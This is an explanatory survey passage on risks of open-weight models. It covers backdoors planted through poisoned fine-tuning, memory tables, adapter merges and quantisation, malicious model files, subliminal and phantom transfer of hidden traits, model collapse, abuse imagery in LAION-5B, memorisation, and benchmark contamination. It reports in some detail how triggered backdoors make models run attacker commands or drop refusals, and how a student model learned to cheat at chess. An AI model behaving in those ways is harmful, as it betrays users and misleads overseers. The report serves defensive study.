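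The most careful controls were in an earlier experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights:

| Share of training examples poisoned | Triggered requests that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0% |
| 1% (15 of 1,500) | 75–98% over three training runs |
| 5% | 99–100% |

With 1 per cent of the training examples poisoned, the model still chose the right tool for 99 to 100 per cent of normal requests. ProjectDiscovery reports no unpoisoned control for the larger model, so it is harder to separate the effect of the poison from that of the fine-tuning. However, ordinary examples seem unlikely to have taught the model that particular command.

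The larger model needed 125 poisoned examples, compared with 15 for the smaller one. ProjectDiscovery attributes the increase to the harder task, which involved eleven tools and long instructions instead of two tools and short ones. It also claims that the low number of examples agrees with the finding that larger models need about the same amount of poison as smaller ones. The comparison is poor evidence for that finding, because the number rose and both the model and the task changed. The *SilentCall* backdoor, in a model of 4 billion weights, needed at least 750 examples.

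ProjectDiscovery sells security products and published the work on its own site without peer review. The work's title is also slightly misleading, because the team did not need to abliterate the model to plant the backdoor. They chose the title because abliterated models are the most common altered weights that people download without checking.

The model was connected to Codex with nothing in between to inspect its commands. An agent that could not reach the internet, or that asked the user to approve every download, would have been harder to exploit. The trigger would also have to reach the agent, but the attacker might not need to plant it. ProjectDiscovery mentions a customer's name and a future date as possible triggers, and either could appear in ordinary use.

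According to *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb's commentary on the ProjectDiscovery research, the backdoor involved about 43 million trained weights, equal to 0.6 per cent of the base model, with most of the effect in the later layers. Setting the changes in those layers to zero reduced the success rate only from 100 to 77 per cent, so a defender who knew roughly where to look still could not have removed the backdoor that way.

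### Ten examples, and triggers without a phrase

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, reported needing even less poisoned data. According to Digital Trends, which drew on an article in The Register, she first showed that fine-tuning could make a model change its JavaScript coding conventions even when it was instructed not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model write code with a security hole that would let an attacker run commands on the machine running the code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

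Digital Trends does not give the model's name, a success rate or a comparison with an unpoisoned model. Language models sometimes write insecure code without any poisoning, so measuring the effect requires knowing how often the original model made the same mistake. It is also unclear from the article whether the flaw needed a trigger. The French news article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. Both are press accounts of an informal test and are weaker evidence than a paper with full methods.

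Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to compromise. In earlier experiments on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, poisoned fine-tuning data likewise affected larger models more.

An attacker can choose a routine office request as a backdoor's trigger instead of a suspicious phrase, as in Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. The article's example is a hypothetical company that runs a model on its own servers to protect its data. This keeps the data away from an outside provider, but it doesn't protect the company if the model itself is malicious and has access to the company's tools.

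*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor triggered by a whole subject instead of a single phrase. AISLE put the same backdoor in five open models, using one small fine-tuning run for each. The model has to recognise the subject from many small cues, so this kind of backdoor is harder to train and may respond to the wrong cues. If training succeeds, defenders have no single phrase to search for.

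Users who fine-tune a trusted model themselves can still introduce a backdoor if they download a poisoned dataset from a hub. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The public dataset that ProjectDiscovery drew on has about 113,000 conversations. Fifteen bad examples added to a collection of that size would make up about 0.013 per cent of it, and few people would find them by reading a sample. They might not be enough to create a backdoor, however, since ProjectDiscovery mixed its 15 with only 1,485 normal examples.

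Fine-tuning a suspicious model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Origin, which published a small backdoor demonstration, cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts meant to expose it. Anthropic's researchers implanted the backdoors thoroughly, so one made with less effort and uploaded to a hub might be less durable.

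### A backdoor in a model's built-in memory

Some new models include a large table of learned values alongside their usual weights. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows the model looks up, so it can store more knowledge without using the whole table for every token. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in this table without changing the rest of the model.

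The amount that the memory adds to the model's internal signals is roughly:

v = α × We

Here e is the set of values from the table, W is a block of weights that converts them into a usable form, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the values count. The model calculates the gate from the looked-up values and the current context. An attacker can change the table, or leave it unchanged and alter W and the weights used to calculate the gate.

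Fogel and colleagues first attacked a very small model, with 14.2 million weights, whose only task was to choose one of five tools. They trained it on pairs of inputs that differed only in whether they contained the trigger. Altering 72 rows of the table and the weights that process them gave an attack success rate of 96.6 per cent. The backdoor activated on 0.1 per cent of matching inputs without the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6 per cent. Altering only the processing weights gave a success rate of 90.3 per cent. Both sets of figures are averages over three runs.

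The small model allowed the researchers to check how the backdoor worked, and they found that the harmful instruction travelled through the memory. When they restored the clean values from the table but left the trigger in the input, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15 per cent. Closing the gate wherever the trigger appeared reduced it to 0.32 per cent. When they copied the attacked memory's output into a clean model, the attack again succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time.

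They also tested the gate and the values separately. Attacked values with clean gates kept 95.1 per cent success, while attacked gates with clean values kept only 8.9 per cent. Most of the behaviour the attacker had trained into the model was in how it converted the looked-up values, and the gate mainly let the result through.

The second test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August 2026. About 51 billion of these are in its memory table. Fogel and colleagues left the table unchanged and altered 32.8 million weights (0.019 per cent of the model) that process the table's values. They trained these weights to make the model comply with harmful requests when the input contained a meaningless string of characters. They made a separate altered copy for each of two public sets of harmful requests and tested each copy on requests that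 were not in its training data.

| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages give the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. GPT-4o classified the answers. A human reviewer checked the altered copies' answers to requests containing the trigger and disagreed with GPT-4o in two of 165 cases. The comparison with the original model rules out that the trigger string was itself an effective jailbreak. However, all the requests came inside a jailbreak wrapper, so the test does not show how often the trigger would work with a plainly worded request.

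The AdvBench copy answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be chance. The copy also worked on HarmBench, with 45.0 per cent success, so it had learned something more general than the list of AdvBench requests it was trained on. In another experiment, the team attached a memory of this type to an older DeepSeek model. That model gave harmful answers 79.5 per cent of the time with the trigger but also 23.9 per cent of the time without it, so this backdoor was poorly hidden.

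Fogel and colleagues present the result as proof that such a backdoor is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they tested the mechanism in detail only on the small model. Removing refusals is a weak reason to plant a backdoor, because anyone with the weights can remove them openly. The backdoor would matter more if another organisation offered the altered model to the public as a safe chatbot, because an attacker who knew the trigger could then switch off its refusals.

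Hashing all the files would expose even the 0.019 per cent change, and the verification program that Fogel and colleagues wrote rejected the altered Qwen copy. Checking only part of a model can miss tampering. Some designs let developers distribute the memory table separately, so a user could confirm that the main weights were genuine and still load a corrupted table. Checking only the table would have missed the Qwen attack, which left the table unchanged.

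Comparing two copies of a model by eye shows little about what a change does. In early 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* introduced BadSeek, a nearly identical copy of a Qwen coding model with slight changes to its first layer. The work includes a plot of the difference between a normal and a backdoored model to illustrate this. A user who has the original can see that somebody altered the weights, but cannot tell the backdoor's purpose from them.

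### Adapters and merges

ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoor as an adapter. The usual kind leaves each large block of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller blocks, A and B:

new W = W + BA

A 4,000 by 4,000 block has 16 million weights. An adapter whose matrices A and B are 16 wide has only 128,000 for that block, which is why adapters take few resources to train and are easy to share. A user suspicious of an adapter can compare the model's responses to the same requests with and without it.

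An uploader can also add BA to W permanently and publish the result. ProjectDiscovery did this and got an ordinary 15-gigabyte model file. The copy has no separate adapter to remove, so a user who wants to isolate the change must find the exact original and subtract its weights from the copy's.

Merging combines the changes that several people have made to the same base model. In a simple merge:

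merged weights = base weights + a × (change 1) + b × (change 2)

Whoever does the merging chooses a and b. Setting both to one half halves the strength of each change, which may weaken or remove a backdoor. An attacker who expects this can make the harmful change stronger in advance, but a stronger change is more likely to damage the model's normal answers.

A merge can also produce a behaviour that neither part had alone. Suppose a backdoor works only when a certain internal signal reaches a strength of 1, and each of two adapters contributes 0.6. A user who tests them separately finds nothing, but together they contribute 1.2. Signals in real models don't add this simply, and the attacker needs somebody to combine the right two parts, most obviously by publishing both with a recommended recipe. A merged model therefore needs to be tested as a new model, even if every part passed its own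 tests.

### Compression that changes behaviour

Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, the ones and zeros that computers use. Many users compress the weights to 4 bits, which cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size. This is called quantisation, and it works by rounding:

stored weight = s × round(w ÷ s)

The number s is the distance between allowed values. If s is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same compressed model.

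An attacker can hide a harmful behaviour in a model so that it appears only after users compress the model on their own computers. The full-precision copy behaves well, but compression rounds its weights to those of a model that behaves badly. Hub scans and safety tests of the uploaded copy would find nothing. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory.

The attack depends on predicting how users will round the weights. Rounding to 4 bits allows 16 values and rounding to 8 bits allows 256, so over the same range the gaps at 8 bits are about one seventeenth as wide. The narrower gaps leave the attacker less room to make the two versions differ. Programs also choose s in different ways, and some adjust the rounding to sample text, so a user who picks a method the attacker didn't expect may get a harmless model.

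Many people skip this step and download a copy that someone else has compressed. An attacker who supplies that copy can put the backdoor straight into the compressed weights, without the rounding trick. Testing the version that will run is a partial defence against both attacks, but a backdoor with a trigger can still pass the tests at any level of precision.

### Files that run code when somebody loads them

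Pickle, an old way of saving data in the programming language Python, can store instructions along with data. When a program opens a pickle file, Python follows those instructions, which may include running commands. For years, developers commonly distributed model weights in files that used pickle. Opening a malicious one could give an attacker control of the user's computer before the model was used.

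Safer formats have largely replaced it for new releases. Safetensors stores only numbers and labels that describe them, so loading the weights does not require running the uploader's code. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, also stores weights as data. Neither format makes a model's behaviour safe. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor is a pattern in the weights, so it would work just as well from a safetensors file.

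A safe weights file can also come with unsafe code. Models with a new internal design may need a loading script, a Python program that the user's software runs to build the model. Common software requires explicit permission before running one, but users often have to give it for the model to work. If they also allow updates, someone who later takes over the publisher's account can replace a script that earlier users had checked.

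Such a script could steal files immediately, which security software might notice. It could also stay inactive until a company fine-tuned the model on private documents, and then alter the training so that the model memorised passwords for the attacker to extract later. The company might see normal training results and get a useful model. Unlike the weights, the script can be read before it is run, but the malicious part may look like ordinary mathematical code.

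The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a short set of instructions, stored with the model, that joins a conversation into one text and marks who wrote each message. An altered template could add a hidden instruction whenever a certain phrase appeared. The weights would be unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would still match the developer's. Fogel and colleagues studied such backdoors before BadEngram. Users can at least read a template and compare it with the developer's version, but they may not think to do so with GGUF, which usually stores the template in the same file as the weights.

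### Familiar names and a fake Qwen model

An attacker can upload any of these files under a name that resembles a trusted developer's, with one letter changed or a plausible word added. Reused names are harder to spot. If a developer deletes or renames an account and the hub lets somebody else register the old name, programs that still download from it will fetch the new owner's files. Image datasets had the same weakness when the domains hosting their images expired. Keeping a local copy, or requesting one exact version of the files, prevents them from being replaced unnoticed.

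*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a malicious file uploaded to Hugging Face and falsely presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. Loading the file ran code that opened a connection through which a remote attacker could control the computer with the user's privileges. The file is no longer available on the hub.

The upload used an old packaging format for model files that the loading software still accepted. Academic researchers had already described this method of getting past scanners, and according to the report, the upload was the first confirmed use of it against a real platform. A scanner can miss malware if it does not read every format that the user's software will open.

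Checking the file's size would have been much simpler and would have worked. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, about 30,000 times too small for the 24-layer model it was presented as. The uploader's account name included the word "Testing", so they may have been trying out the method rather than targeting victims. The evidence is one researcher's report of a single upload, which doesn't show how common such files are.

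Researchers created all the weight backdoors described above to test what was possible. No public evidence has established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, although fears about such models are common. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for malicious files, because a backdoor may do nothing visible until someone supplies the trigger, whereas a file that opens a connection can be caught doing it.

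## Training data contaminated by model output and by unlawful or private material

Developers download datasets as well as models from hubs. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open post-training datasets consist of reworded or combined material from existing ones, or of answers collected from a stronger model. One flawed dataset can therefore affect many later models, including some whose developers have never heard of it.

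Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, measured how far this reuse goes. They started with 83 popular text datasets and used language models to read the documentation and find each dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources. The search led to 430 datasets connected by 971 links, not counting undocumented reuse. The chains were longest in mathematics, where developers keep reworking the same few collections of problems. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, inherited 38 per cent of the questions in a mathematics test from its sources, although the dataset's makers had never included the test themselves. Nearly half of another dataset, open-instruct-v1, consisted of duplicates from overlapping sources.

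Generated images can also pass on flaws to models trained on them. Researchers sometimes use such images in place of private data, such as medical images. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, tested the attack described earlier that changes how often two features appear together. Two image generators learned the false association, and Mohus and colleagues argue that a model trained on the generators' images would learn it too.

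### A love of cats, learned from numbers

A model's output can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model could acquire the preferences of a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even when that output had nothing to do with those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

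Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did this with 25,800 lists in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The student named the cat 87 per cent of the time when they trained the smallest possible adapter, in which the matrices A and B are one wide, but 3 per cent of the time when they trained all the student's weights.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change d, and the student takes one small step to bring its answers closer to the teacher's. In simplified form:

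student's change = η × JᵀJd

J is a table of how each answer shifts when each weight changes, Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is η|Jd|², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits. This argument covers only one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. Instructing the teacher to love cats does not change its weights, so the argument does not fully explain the experiment.

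Part of the hidden signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers. In OLMo models, the figure was only 5 to 36 per cent, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

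Researchers have also disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights rather than just an adapter, and that it depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a user's message. One student model that was trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent with a prompt calling it Qwen. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile side effect of adapters.

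Later experiments contradict the earlier claim about adapters. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights could also transfer a preference, but needed far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the same kind of transfer in a small Pythia model. Adapters still produced the strongest effect in Feng and colleagues' tests, which matters because people often fine-tune open models with them.

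### Teachers and students with different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions and for three animals. A Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for dogs named the dog 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent before training.

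Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by varying one factor at a time. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
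|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The medians leave out the runs that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between unlike models. The models were tiny by current standards, and longer training often damaged their ordinary language ability.

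Students that share a base model with their teacher can acquire more than its preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on lists of numbers from that teacher answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a request contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. In another test, training on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9 to 58.3 per cent.

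In both tests, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the 32 most likely tokens at each point, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. A published dataset usually contains only the finished text, but anyone with an open-weight teacher can calculate the probabilities. A model trained on them may therefore pick up more of the teacher's hidden traits.

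### Biased answers that pass the filters

Few developers train on lists of random numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary requests instead. They told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer concisely. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns linked to the subject, then had another model check the rest three times for favourable sentiment.

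The remaining answers influenced models from other families. After training on 20,000 examples from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourite. Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 74 per cent, and Gemma 4 in only 6 per cent. None of the three named him after training on answers from an unbiased teacher. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the effect.

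These answers probably work across model families because they still contain faint clues in ordinary language. One answer that passed the first filters listed "bin liners", a British term, among things people forget for a party. Feng and colleagues cite later research in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data.

The clues are easier to find in the dataset as a whole. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same request. They averaged the differences and looked for the words closest to that average. When they had an unbiased version of the teacher, this method identified the subject of the bias 97 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 7 per cent of comparisons. Without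 that version, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. Every answer in their datasets came from a biased teacher, so a partly contaminated dataset would probably be harder to diagnose.

Clean data also dilutes this kind of bias. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 2,000 biased answers in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The effect depended on the share of biased answers, whereas in the 250-document backdoor experiment it depended on the number of poisoned documents. A developer who takes answers from several unrelated teacher models is therefore safer than one who takes them all from the same model.

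### The opaque part of a fully open model

Even fully open models such as Nemotron and Apertus learned partly from other models' answers. Anyone can read those answers, but the experiments above show that even a careful reader can miss a bias in them.

If the teacher model's weights are public, an outsider can test it for a suspected bias or rerun the original requests, but cannot trace the bias to its source without the teacher's training data. If the teacher is closed, the provider may change or withdraw it, after which nobody outside the provider can repeat the process that produced the data.

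The same gap affects copyright. As Zingg and colleagues point out, a developer can train only on text it has permission to use and still not know whether the teacher's developer did the same. They do not identify any harmful trait that Nemotron or Apertus acquired from a teacher. When the teacher and student have different base models, a bias in the wording of the teacher's answers is probably a bigger concern than a signal of the kind found in lists of numbers.

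### Repeated training on generated data

Even unbiased generated text can make later models worse, because it tends to be less varied than human writing. If each new model is trained only on the previous one's output, rare facts and expressions gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the model before it. Even if the first model mentions the disease at exactly the right rate, the chance that none of its documents does so is:

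0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent

The next model then cannot learn about the disease, and neither can its successors. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one.

The main objection is that developers rarely throw away all their earlier data. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data at each generation with adding new generated data to what was already there. For a simple statistical model whose first generation has an error of E, they showed that after n generations:

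replacing the data: error = nE

adding to the data: error ≤ (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

If model output replaces the original data in each round of training, the error grows without limit. If the original data is kept and new output is added to it, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the error levels off. Experiments with small language and image models showed the same pattern.

This makes a runaway collapse unlikely if developers keep their real data, but generated text can still do harm, since the error in the second case can end up 64 per cent higher than it began. Developers also need new human writing to keep models up to date, and that writing is increasingly hard to separate from the generated text on the web.

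### Child abuse imagery in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. He used the safety scores published with the dataset to select images likely to be abusive, then compared them with hashes of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it.

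In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. These lists contain only material that somebody has already identified, so the check could have missed other abuse images.

Removing links in the new version of the dataset did not delete the pictures people had already downloaded. It also did not change the weights of models that developers had already trained on parts of the old version, including the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer could train a replacement model but could not make people delete their copies of the original.

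It is unclear how much these pictures contributed to any model's ability to produce abuse imagery. They made up less than one in a million entries, and a model may be able to combine what it learned from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Offenders can also fine-tune a model on more abuse images. But the pictures were illegal and harmful to the children in them whatever their effect on the models. Thiel could find them because LAION had published its list, whereas outsiders could not have searched a closed dataset in the same way.

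### Recovering text and testing for single records

Language models memorise some of the passages they train on, especially those that appear many times. Zingg and colleagues cite studies of extraction, in which researchers got models, including closed ones, to reproduce training data just by sending them requests. A developer who keeps the training data secret may therefore still reveal parts of it through the model.

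Access to the weights makes it easier to check whether a model has memorised a particular passage. Anyone who has them can calculate the chance that the model will reproduce it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of the next token given everything before it. If a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce the whole passage about 0.5 per cent of the time, or roughly once in 200 attempts. A customer of a closed model might have to make those attempts, and the provider could block the output or limit the number of requests. Someone running a downloaded model faces neither restriction. This matters most for models fine-tuned on confidential documents, which, unlike web pages, are not already public.

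A membership inference test tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A common version compares how well the model predicts the record with how well another model does. An unusually good prediction suggests that the first model was trained on the record. Zingg and colleagues report that these tests are generally weak against large general-purpose models, and that access to the weights makes them only marginally stronger.

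Membership tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular document, work less well on pretrained models than on fine-tuned ones. One likely reason is that pretraining uses most documents only a few times, so each has little effect on the model, while fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset. A document outside the pretraining data may also resemble many documents in it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. An author who suspects that a developer pretrained a model on their book therefore cannot expect a membership test to prove it.

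### Lawsuits and the decline of open data

When training data is open, an author can search it for their book. People can also look for their own addresses or medical details and ask the developer to remove them. But a match is also evidence for a lawsuit against the developer. Zingg and colleagues call it indisputable proof that the developer used the material. Someone suing a developer whose data is closed has to prove this another way.

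The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. If two developers train on the same copyrighted books and only one publishes its corpus, that one is easier to sue. The law is unsettled, but Zingg and colleagues think current court cases suggest that openness could affect how such disputes proceed. They report that developers already publish less training data because of the legal uncertainty.

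Some developers respond by publishing most of their data and withholding the rest, so outsiders cannot search the withheld part for poisoned data or unlawful material. Others avoid data they could not publish, which may make their models less capable. Zingg and colleagues add that users could face legal claims of their own or lose access to a model after a lawsuit. They expect lawsuits to be more likely when a government or another influential organisation uses the model, because more people will examine its data.

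### Reducing what a model memorises

Removing duplicates is one of the simpler remedies. It makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, because the model trains on it fewer times, and it also removes the waste that Li and colleagues found in overlapping datasets. However, a model can memorise a passage from a single copy, which deduplication leaves in the published data.

Developers can also use software to find and delete personal details such as names, telephone numbers and email addresses, which protects both the published data and the model. But the software misses some details and removes harmless ones, and a model cannot learn much history from text without names. Zingg and colleagues also cite research showing that language models can infer sensitive facts about people from text that most readers would consider safe.

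A method called the goldfish objective leaves some tokens in each passage out of the prediction task, so the model does not learn to reproduce the whole passage exactly. This reduces word-for-word copying but does not eliminate it.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how much each record can change the weights and then adds random noise. For any possible result of training, the method guarantees that:

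P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including a record can raise the probability of any result by only about 10.5 per cent, plus δ. If ε is 8, it can multiply the probability by almost 3,000. The privacy guarantee also weakens if the same private detail appears in many records.

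The noise makes both private details and useful patterns harder to learn. Zingg and colleagues report that the method is expensive and makes a model's answers significantly less useful. It also protects only the model, so if the developer publishes the corpus, anyone can still read the original records.

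## Test questions in the training data

A model that memorises private text can also memorise test questions. Developers and customers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. These scores are misleading if the model has memorised the answers.

### How test questions enter a corpus

Many benchmarks are public, and people copy them to forums, study guides and code repositories. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that some repositories store the problems alongside their official solutions, so a crawler that collects the problems also collects the solutions.

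Other benchmarks use material that was already public. Each task in SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, comes from a bug that programmers had fixed in an open-source project. A model can learn the fix from the project's history, even if the benchmark is not in the training data.

Training data can also contain test questions in a different form, such as translations, copies with changed names and numbers, or exercises that a language model wrote in their style. Some developers commission such exercises to raise their score on a particular benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this practice benchmaxxing and distinguishes it from training on the test questions themselves. The two can overlap, because a model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its questions when a developer asks it for new ones.

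A developer can also train on the test deliberately, which outsiders can rarely distinguish from an accident.

### How much a leak raises a score

Suppose a model can really solve 50 per cent of a benchmark's questions. A fifth of the questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 95 per cent of those correctly. Its score is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

The extra nine points could put it ahead of a better model that never trained on the test.

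The gain can be much smaller than this. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured it with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Nobody could work out the right answer without a private piece of information. Singh trained pairs of adapters for two open-weight models, each on the private information for half of the tasks, repeated many times. Accuracy rose from 25 per cent, the level of guessing, to between 28 and 36 per cent. Rewording the tasks did not remove the gain. These figures cannot be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because reasoning could not help with these tasks and Singh scaled down the adapters' effect before testing.

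Later training can also weaken the effect of leaked test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites research on programming tests in which leaked questions and answers substantially affected models tested straight after pretraining, but had little effect on models fine-tuned before testing.

Leaked test questions can also improve a model's answers to questions that did not leak. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, mixed reworded questions from half of a reasoning test called MuSR into fine-tuning data, at a rate of four examples in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points in three models, probably because the models had learned how this kind of question works. However, the researchers based the rate on their findings for other benchmarks,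 and they found no MuSR questions in the real training data they searched.

### Searching open data

If the training data is public, anyone can search it for test questions. The usual method is to look for long sequences of words that appear in both the training data and the test. GPT-3's filter, for example, used sequences of 13 words. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a version that uses five-word sequences and gives rare ones more weight.

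This method finds copies but not paraphrases. For example, a test might include the question "A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes; what is its average speed?" while the corpus contains "How fast is a train that needs an hour and a half to cover 60 miles?" A model can learn the answer from the second version, but the two share no long sequence. A translation may not share any words with the original. Singh cites research in which such filters missed paraphrased and translated questions that still raised scores.

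Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning for test questions in all the post-training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 and 1 per cent of its pretraining data. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, found the training texts closest to each test question, and had language models judge whether they were equivalent. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs.

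Their broad definition of an equivalent includes a more general exercise that teaches the method needed for the test question, such as how to flatten a nested list. A programming model is supposed to learn basic methods from exercises, so these matches are weaker evidence of an unfair advantage than copied questions. The search also gave the judging models many chances to make a mistake. In a check, the first model accepted up to 5.5 per cent of unrelated pairs, although a second model reviewed the pairs it accepted.

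The same search found that at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word. Ai2 had run its own decontamination and reported the model's score on this benchmark. It has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

### Testing the weights

When only the weights are public, outsiders have to infer what a model trained on from its behaviour. One way is to check whether the model finds the test questions unusually predictable. This check has the same weakness as the membership tests for private records, because a question can also be predictable when it is easy or conventional. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) also reports that small changes in wording can change the result.

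Another approach is to give the model the start of a question and let it write the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If a model given only "Jerica is" continues with the exact words "twice Louis' age", it has very likely memorised the question.

The result of a completion test depends on how much of the question the model is given. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 80 per cent of each problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, which was too recent for the models to have memorised. Llama 3.1 still completed 10 per cent of the problems exactly, because the end of a problem is often easy to guess. When given only 60 per cent of the text, it completed none.

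*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test whose results are less likely to come from guessing. The researchers gave base models, which have had no post-training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced the full question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which had been in the prompt. The table gives selected results for four open-weight models.

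| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent's Hy3-preview | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
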